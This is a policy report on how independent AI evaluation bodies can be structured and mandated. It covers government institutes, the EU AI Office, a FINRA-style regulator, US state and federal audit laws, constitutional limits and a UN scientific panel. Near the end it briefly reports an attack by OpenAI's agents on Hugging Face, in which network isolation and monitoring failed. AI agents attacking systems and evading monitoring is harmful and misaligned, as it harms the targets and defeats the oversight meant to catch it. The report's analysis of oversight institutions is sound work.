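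The immediate loss was smaller than the new names might suggest. Both institutes continued to test models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman leading the effort to give CAISI a statute, said in January 2026 that the institute had kept many of its functions under both administrations. But in Britain, a ministerial decision meant that the institute would no longer serve as a public evaluator of biased AI.

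#### The institutes in 2026

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April of the following year, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

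CAISI kept testing, but the tests seem to have had little influence. When the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, blocked two Anthropic models under export controls, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Transformer's judgement of CAISI's influence deserves some caution, because Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety work. The dismissal and the halt to publication are more concrete than that judgement.

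AISI prospered over the same period without a statute. By July it had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced another £120 million for it in October. AISI also has close links to the prime minister through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who has advised him on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion.

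In November AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked them to publish the letter. METR has no comparable influence over a government. But AISI's letter was published because Burnham wanted it to be, and the American administration had chosen not to let CAISI's reports be published.

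AISI's most serious problem in 2026 came from the United States. It receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In September the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, although AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By mid-October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

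Parliament could make access a condition of selling AI in Britain. If Washington objected again, developers would face conflicting demands from two governments and might obey their home government. The security plans British ministers announced in October did not address whether to require access. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

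Both institutes were still units inside government at the end of November. The website that published De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) places AISI within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names a different department for digital affairs, so ministers may have moved AISI.

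CAISI's name may have changed again. An Associated Press report, carried in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The likely reason is a late-September order from President Trump, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

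#### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside the department that handles digital policy. The Commission can reorganise it about as easily as British ministers can reorganise AISI. Unlike AISI, however, the Commission has statutory powers under the AI Act. It can evaluate models, demand documents and require a developer to reduce a risk. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

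Only the EU's legislators can take those powers away, and developers can challenge decisions in the EU's courts. The weakness is that the European commissioners have the final say on fines and may be negotiating trade with the American government at the same time, so they could prefer to overlook a breach that the AI Office's staff find. Staff can obtain clearance for EU classified information, but member states decide how much of their own intelligence to share.

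### Agencies founded by statute

A statute could have made some of the changes at CAISI harder. Legislation can fix a body's purpose and duties, require it to publish its findings and give its head a set term. A government that wants to change any of these then has to persuade legislators to amend the law or risk a lawsuit.

Members of Congress have tried for years to write CAISI into law. A Senate bill from February 2026 revived an earlier version that had left committee in 2024 (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill on the same subject (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If these bills have not become law when a new Congress begins in January, they will lapse and supporters would have to start again. Democrats will then take over the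 majority (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026), although both bills had sponsors from both parties.

Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that this is twice what CAISI received in each of the previous three fiscal years, and that Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. The larger federal draft puts the annual sum at $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

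The bill would make CAISI's position more secure without giving it much more power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could do roughly what it does now, a little better. Developers could still refuse to work with it. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI needs more authority and whether it should leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses it.

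Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may see safety testing as an obstacle. The Energy Department, for example, has national security expertise and supercomputers. CAISI would still be subject to the priorities of whichever department housed it.

Even a statutory agency can lose its funding. When Congress authorises $100 million, it permits that spending but does not provide the money, and a later appropriation can be much smaller. A determined president may also act against an agency before the courts can rule. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had been an independent agency in law since 1998, but the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025 although Congress had not passed a law abolishing it. A statute makes a body politically and legally harder to close, but how much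 harder depends on whether courts and legislators are willing to enforce it.

### Google's proposal for an industry-funded regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join and pay fees, which allow FINRA to offer competitive salaries without using the federal budget. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, still approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

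In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for the most advanced AI. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

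AEF-1's minimum is roughly thirty days, but "up to" makes thirty days a maximum, so a developer could submit a model much closer to release. A review just before release would also come too late for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

Nguyen and colleagues find five other gaps in the design. The first is a lack of independence, because companies would fund the body that judges them, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. On FINRA's board, public members must outnumber industry representatives, but public members can also acquire conflicts of interest, so board rules alone cannot ensure independence. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to write the safety standards, but would let companies pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a public-interest record would run the evaluations, perhaps RAND working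 with a digital rights group.

FINRA never had to deal with national security, because its inspections do not produce military secrets. A body with early access to every leading American model would be an obvious target for spies. It could become a branch of the intelligence agencies, without their usual protections, if it worked too closely with them, but with too little contact it could miss capabilities that a hostile state finds first. The article recommends a small group with security clearances that would tell the evaluators about threats but not write their tests. Findings would be divided from the start into three tiers: public ratings, details for the developer, and classified material.

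The proposal also offers little to people outside the American industry. Allied governments may not accept its certificates, and the public may distrust a body that ignores jobs and privacy. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups and protect some funding for assessments of people's rights.

Evaluation bodies also lack secure access and expert staff, since developers grant access at their own discretion and employ most of the experts. The article proposes tying several years of company funding to several years of access, including to models in internal use, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. It also calls for scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

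The last gap is measurement, because models change after testing and there is no settled method for assessing them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and admit that its early findings are provisional.

The article claims that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part", but its remedies suggest it was harder than that. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes them within one organisation, whereas the article would divide standards, testing tools and evaluations among institutions with different funders. That is probably a better design, but it keeps little of FINRA's model beyond industry funding. American courts also limit how much public power a private body can hold, so Congress would have to define the supervisor's role carefully. The SEC would be an odd choice for that role because its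 expertise is in securities.

### When public bodies should run the evaluations

A country can use different legal forms for different tasks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), studied nine systems of outside auditing to work out which tasks a government should keep for itself. Eight were American: aircraft certification, radio device authorisation, medical software approval, audits of company accounts, risk monitoring of financial securities, and three cybersecurity systems, covering nuclear plants, the power grid and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

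They propose a decision in three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. Severe or poorly understood risks, claims that are costly to verify and sensitive information all call for a public body, or for an auditor whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private auditors, provided they do not need sensitive information.
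3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Officials help to collect the evidence on cybersecurity at nuclear plants and judge it themselves, because an attack could be catastrophic, the information is secret and there are few operators. At the opposite extreme, private parties do most of the work for radio devices, because there are far too many for officials to test, the potential harm is low and the tests are simple.

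Stein and colleagues propose involving public bodies directly in testing advanced AI for critical risks when the tests need sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine company governance, most security practices and results on standard benchmarks. As rules mature, governments can give private auditors more of the work, as they have in aviation and the life sciences.

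The study has two important weaknesses. First, it shows how governments divide the work and assumes that the division broadly suits the risks, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits were effective. Second, they treat public scrutiny as the reason a public body can be highly independent. CAISI's experience in 2026 makes that less convincing, because the public cannot scrutinise unpublished assessments.

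Their staffing estimate of hundreds of full-time auditors in a jurisdiction like the United States is also rough. They scaled the number of public staff in each industry to an American AI industry worth $25 billion. Aviation's 1,800 staff became 600 to 900, the 40 who work on nuclear cybersecurity became 1,250 to 2,000, and accounting came out at fewer than 30. The estimate depends heavily on which industry AI most resembles, and the AI industry has grown since.

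Even so, CAISI is probably far too small for the proposed role. It had about $15 million in 2026, including half of a two-year loan. If it employed 200 people, that would be $75,000 per person for salaries, computing power and everything else.

Governments can stretch a small staff by working with outside experts. Thurnherr, Stein and colleagues suggest that public institutes develop some tests jointly with contractors, which combines specialist skills with possible access to classified information. This suggests dividing the work between a non-profit and a government unit. A non-profit can start soonest and publish without a minister's permission, so it suits founders without government backing. A government unit can handle the classified work. Both would be safer with a statute that requires developers to cooperate and the government to publish what it safely can.

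In the table below, "overruling" a body means changing its official finding. Developers and governments may still be free to ignore a finding even if nobody has changed it.

| Form | Who can close it | Who can redirect it | Who can cut its budget | Who can overrule it | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit (METR) | Its board, or a court in serious cases | Its board, within its charitable purpose | Donors | Nobody outside, unless a contract or law allows it | Only with government sponsorship |
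| Commercial firm | Its owners or creditors | Its owners and directors | Clients and investors | Nobody outside, unless a contract or law allows it | With sponsorship; foreign owners make it harder |
| Government unit without its own powers (AISI, CAISI) | Ministers or the president's officials | The same people | The government and the legislature | Its parent department | Yes, for cleared staff |
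| Government unit whose parent has statutory powers (EU AI Office) | The Commission, though its legal duties remain | The Commission, within the AI Act | The Commission and the EU's budget authorities | The commissioners; EU courts can annul their decisions | Yes, but member states control their own secrets |
| Agency founded by statute | The legislature in law; a determined executive may try | The legislature, and the executive within the statute | The legislature; the executive may withhold money | Courts, and ministers if the statute allows it | Yes, for cleared staff |
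| Industry-funded regulator (FINRA model) | The legislature, or the supervisor by withdrawing recognition | Its board and the supervisor | Its board; member companies can press for lower fees | The supervisor, then the courts | Only through a special arrangement with the government |

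## Getting a mandate from national and state law

By December 2026 several American states had passed laws on independent AI evaluation, members of Congress had published two federal proposals, and the EU had begun to enforce its own rules. The measures differ in whether anyone approves the evaluator, whether a developer must accept one, and what happens if the developer refuses. The weakest American measure is a promise that six companies made at the White House.

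### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

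No statute backs the accord, so no official licenses the auditors, and the law neither defines their independence nor sets a timetable for audits. A company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and might in theory pursue one that advertised an outside audit but never had one. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and its leaders would have to want to bring the case.

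An evaluation body can still use the accord to open negotiations with a company. A company that has promised the president an outside auditor would find it awkward to refuse a written contract with one. That contract can set the length of the engagement, the auditor's access and its right to publish.

### Designation in California and Ohio

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a process for designating IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, designation criteria and suspension procedure for IVOs. This deadline binds only the agency, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so the first designations could come later. Kalkar and colleagues instead treat 2028 as the deadline for evaluators to obtain designation.

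The agency must consider whether an evaluator depends on the company under assessment for its operations or management, and whether it reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. The company may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Each year, the IVO must report changes in its funding and governance that bear on its independence. The statute does not limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client, although the agency could. Conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses are all possible grounds for suspension.

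SB 813 expressly allows companies to build and sell AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version of the bill the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person would have had to overcome that presumption. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed the presumption, which makes designation less valuable to a new evaluation body but also reduces the pressure to attract developers with lenient evaluations. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB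 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill.

AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the same agency by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the registry includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. California should therefore have a public list of people who audit AI, and a smaller group whose expertise the state has recognised. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

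Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the state attorney general license IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues describe a voluntary licence for organisations that are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods for whichever risks they choose to assess. Independence from the industry may be a stricter test than California's, which concerns the IVO's relationship with the company it is assessing. The attorney general could revoke a licence if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. No developer would have to hire an IVO, and the bill lapses if it has not passed when Ohio's legislative session ends on 31 December. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

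### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's HB 5222, which became law in May 2026, created the pilot that rewards verified companies with "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Participation is voluntary.

If a rejected job applicant sued the maker of a screening tool, the maker could present the verification as evidence that it took care, and the applicant could reply that the IVO tested an older version or a different use. This arrangement is more attractive to a company than a scheme that only designates IVOs, because the state has defined what passing means.

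The benefit is worth most to companies that expect ordinary lawsuits. It does little to attract a developer whose worst risk is a rare catastrophe, or one that suspects its product would fail. Even Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, and it would keep voluntary schemes for harm to individuals and property.

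### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to undergo annual independent audits. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Apart from the audit requirement, the law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

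The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and retain a third party every year to audit its compliance. These developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

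The developer, not a public authority, chooses the auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". An auditor that owns shares in the developer clearly has one, but it is less clear whether a consultancy that earns commission on the developer's products does, or whether free computing power creates one.

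Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but AI auditors have barely started to write theirs. Courts could come to refer to an early voluntary standard such as AEF-1 simply because little else exists, so evaluation bodies have a reason to help write it.

The auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may let them read sensitive material only on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Their report must assess internal controls, describe any material departures from the act, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

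The mandate's main limit is that auditors measure the developer largely against its own framework. Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* divides assessment into four jobs: checking compliance with the framework, repeating the developer's capability tests, attacking its safeguards, and judging whether the framework is adequate. The first is the only one Illinois clearly requires. Schwab was writing about New York, whose law requires developers to describe how they use third parties but doesn't require them to use any. Her warning that companies will write cautious frameworks they can easily satisfy also applies to Illinois, where an annual audit may strengthen the incentive to do so.

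#### One developer's timetable

Suppose a privately owned company in San Francisco earned $2 billion in 2026 and sells a frontier model to customers in Illinois. The table shows the first audit's timeline for the company and its auditor. The two dates in October and November 2028 are based on the assumption that the auditor delivers its report on 2 October; the others follow from the act.

| Date | The developer | The auditor |
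|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Has filed a disclosure statement naming its offices, contacts and owners of 5 per cent or more, and has paid its share of the state's administrative costs | No duties yet |
| From 1 January 2027 | Publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours; summarises risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the state in writing | No duties yet |
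| 1 January 2028 | Publishes its framework and starts to follow it; the annual duty to retain an auditor begins | Once hired, confirms that it has no financial interest in the developer and begins work |
| 2 October 2028 | Receives the report | Lead auditor signs the report and certifies the results |
| 1 November 2028 | Has published a summary and a redacted report, and sent the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency | No further duty to publish |
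| By 1 January 2029 | Has reviewed its framework; must retain an auditor again in 2029 | Rechecks its conflicts if it takes the second audit |
| Five years after it withdraws the model | May discard the unredacted report | No duty under the act |

A company that first passed $500 million in revenue in 2028 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. Its audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 1 April.

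The act sets a date for the duty to retain an auditor but none for finishing the first audit. The San Francisco company could sign a contract in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. An audit in January 2028 would be of little use anyway, because the framework would be only days old. The developer and auditor should spend 2027 settling security rules and conflicts, and the auditor should then examine at least six months of records under the new framework.

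Suppose the company promises in its framework to run a biology test before staff use any new model, and the auditors find that staff used two models without it. The auditors must report the departure, the company's explanation and any recommendations for preventing another. The attorney general can sue the company for breaking its framework and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For this company, $1 million is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue. If the company had promised only to "consider" such a test, the auditors might have found no departure.

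A company that hires no auditor faces the same range of penalties. If it hires one and withholds the logs, the auditor can record the obstruction or resign, but the act doesn't give the auditor a right to sue. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The developer can redact trade secrets and security information from what it sends to officials, who may need a court order or an investigation to see the rest. An evaluation body doing this work should therefore have a contractual right to tell the attorney general when a developer has denied it access.

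The law could also change before the first audit. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override them. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits, Illinois can recognise it and let developers meet the state's requirements by following it. The White House Accord would not qualify because it doesn't require audits.

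### The federal proposals

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI-licensed IVOs would audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue twice a year. Cybersecurity Dive describes the audits as a check on compliance with the draft's transparency rules, whereas Fathom argues that IVOs would have to examine the models with their own tools. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines. That favours Fathom's reading, since an auditor who checked only compliance with transparency rules would have little use for such a definition.

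An IVO that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that had opted in. The attorneys general could then ask a court for penalties or an order against the developer. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation and reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

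Seven weeks later the same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (sometimes called the FRONTIER AI Act). A new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs. Developers classed as "very large" would have to be assessed every six months. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, says the Commerce Department would set minimum technical qualifications for IVOs and require them to be institutionally independent of their clients. The department's rules would largely determine how strict that independence is.

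Refusing an assessment could cost more under the federal FRONTIER Act than under Illinois law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce. If that rate applied to a refused assessment, 90 days of refusal could cost up to $90 million, compared with the $1 million Illinois could seek for a first missed audit.

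The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including the company's internal use of it, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The dispute over when a government should block a model would then continue inside the Commerce Department. The post also describes a ban on new state laws about third-party audits of frontier developers. An audit duty already in force might survive such a ban, so the exact wording matters greatly to Illinois.

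LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee in July, where it remained in September. Like the bills on CAISI, it will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress begins in January. Evaluation bodies can reasonably prepare for a federal licence but should not base their budgets on one.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who approves evaluators | Who must accept evaluation, and how often | Independence | Consequence of refusal |
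|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed | No statutory authority | Nobody by law; six companies promised an outside auditor | No legal definition | Publicity and political pressure |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | No control by the assessed company; fee cannot depend on the result | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | A bill that lapses on 31 December unless passed | Attorney general | Nobody | Independence from the AI industry | None |
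| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted as a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody | For the department to judge | Loss of the evidentiary benefit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Large frontier developers, every year | No financial interest either way; fee cannot depend on the result | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISI | Large frontier developers, twice a year | A matter for CAISI's licences | $1 million per violation; possible court order |
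| FRONTIER Act | A bill that lapses in January unless passed | Under secretary of commerce | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Institutional independence from the client | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### Constitutional limits on federal schemes

A federal scheme would give private evaluators a part in enforcing public law, and American courts limit how far Congress can take this. The two relevant sets of cases deal with who can dismiss the people in charge and how much a private body can decide.

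In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court considered the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, on which Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors". Congress had set the board up as a private non-profit, but both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC appointed its members but could remove them only for good cause, and the justices assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. By five votes to four, the Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and let the board continue. In 2021 the SEC dismissed the board's chairman.

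The Court has since moved further towards presidential control. In 2025 its interim orders let Trump remove a member of the National Labor Relations Board, and later FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, while they challenged their dismissals. That December the justices heard Slaughter's case, including whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such commissioners from dismissal. Anyone drafting a federal AI law should assume that a president will be able to dismiss whoever licenses the evaluators, even if the law promises a fixed term. The president cannot dismiss the staff of a genuinely private IVO, but can appoint a licensing official who will withdraw its licence.

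The limits on private power go back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a public commission decided whether to accept them. A private body may therefore help an agency if the agency has real authority over it.

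Litigation over horse racing has tested how much control a US federal agency must have over a private body that writes and enforces rules. In 2020 Congress asked a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected the scheme in 2022 because the FTC could check the rules only for consistency with the statute. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules itself. In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rule-making process but not the authority's enforcement powers. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St Louis sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider.

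The Supreme Court wanted the lower courts to take account of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided a few days earlier. That case concerned a telecommunications subsidy fund. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission decides what telecommunications companies must contribute. In a six-to-three ruling, the Court upheld the arrangement because the company advises the commission, which makes the decision.

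FINRA lost part of a similar case in 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion might have put the firm out of business before any public official looked at the case. The court otherwise allowed FINRA's proceedings to continue.

An IVO that tests and reports, while officials or judges decide what happens next, is clearly compatible with these rulings. Both federal proposals broadly take this approach. The FINRA-style body that Hassabis proposed would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if it could bar a model from the American market on its own authority. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the supervising agency rewrite the body's standards, and by delaying any ban until an official had reviewed the evidence afresh. A dangerous model could remain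 in use during that review, but an emergency order from the agency would cover that period without giving the private body the final decision.

These rulings do not apply to state schemes in the same way, since each state constitution has its own limits, which some state courts apply strictly. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for pest control. Illinois faces little risk of this kind, because its auditors impose nothing on anyone.

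### The European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are insufficient to check whether the developer complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult a board of member-state representatives.

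The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fine for refusal. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $60 million for the San Francisco company in the Illinois example. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

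The same article requires outside experts appointed by the Commission to have relevant expertise and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This is broader than the Illinois test, which covers only ties between the auditor and the developer it audits. An organisation that depends on fees from one developer could have difficulty qualifying to evaluate another. Because the expert's mandate comes from the Commission, the developer cannot choose the expert or end the appointment. But the Act sets no regular schedule for these evaluations, so a body that hopes for this work may wait years for a request.

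Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's courts have also prevented the Commission from delegating broad discretion to outside bodies. Outside experts can collect and interpret evidence, while the Commission decides whether a developer has broken the law and what to do about it.

Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The AI Office does not have to open an evaluation in response, but ignoring a reasoned warning would be hard to defend if the harm later occurred. An evaluation body with no formal role in the EU can still send its evidence to the panel's members.

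Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outside evaluator. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

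Signatories to that chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

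Because evaluators are scarce, developers could often rely on the second exception. A new body can make this harder by answering these calls promptly and keeping a record of its applications. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators or an explanation of why there were none. If a developer said it had found no suitable evaluator, a rejected applicant could give the AI Office evidence to the contrary.

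## Getting recognition across borders without a treaty

An evaluation body with a mandate in Illinois or the EU is a foreign organisation everywhere else. Courts in other countries will usually recognise it as a legal entity, but it has no immunity from local lawsuits, taxes or police searches. Foreign developers can refuse it access, and foreign governments can ignore its findings.

Governments can improve this position without a treaty. They can create a body by resolution within an organisation they already belong to, connect their national authorities in a network, recognise a private foundation or association, or sign a political declaration.

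### Panels created by resolution

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. At most two can share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They summarise existing research in an annual report, which should inform policy without prescribing it, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. The panel does not cover military AI.

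The panel belongs to the UN and needs no legal personality of its own. Its members can probably claim immunities without a new treaty, because a 1946 convention already grants them to experts on UN business. But the resolution gives them no right to test a model, read a developer's documents or question its staff. The UN Secretariat has to support the panel from existing resources, though states, companies and foundations may contribute if they do so publicly. During its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether the panel continues.

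The UN panel published its first brief in September 2026, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The brief found that several layers of protection, including network isolation and monitoring, had failed at once, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* repeats the brief's figures of around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published matching figures in August after its own investigation. The panel could interpret such evidence but had no power to obtain it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then encouraged experts from developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, but could not require them to.

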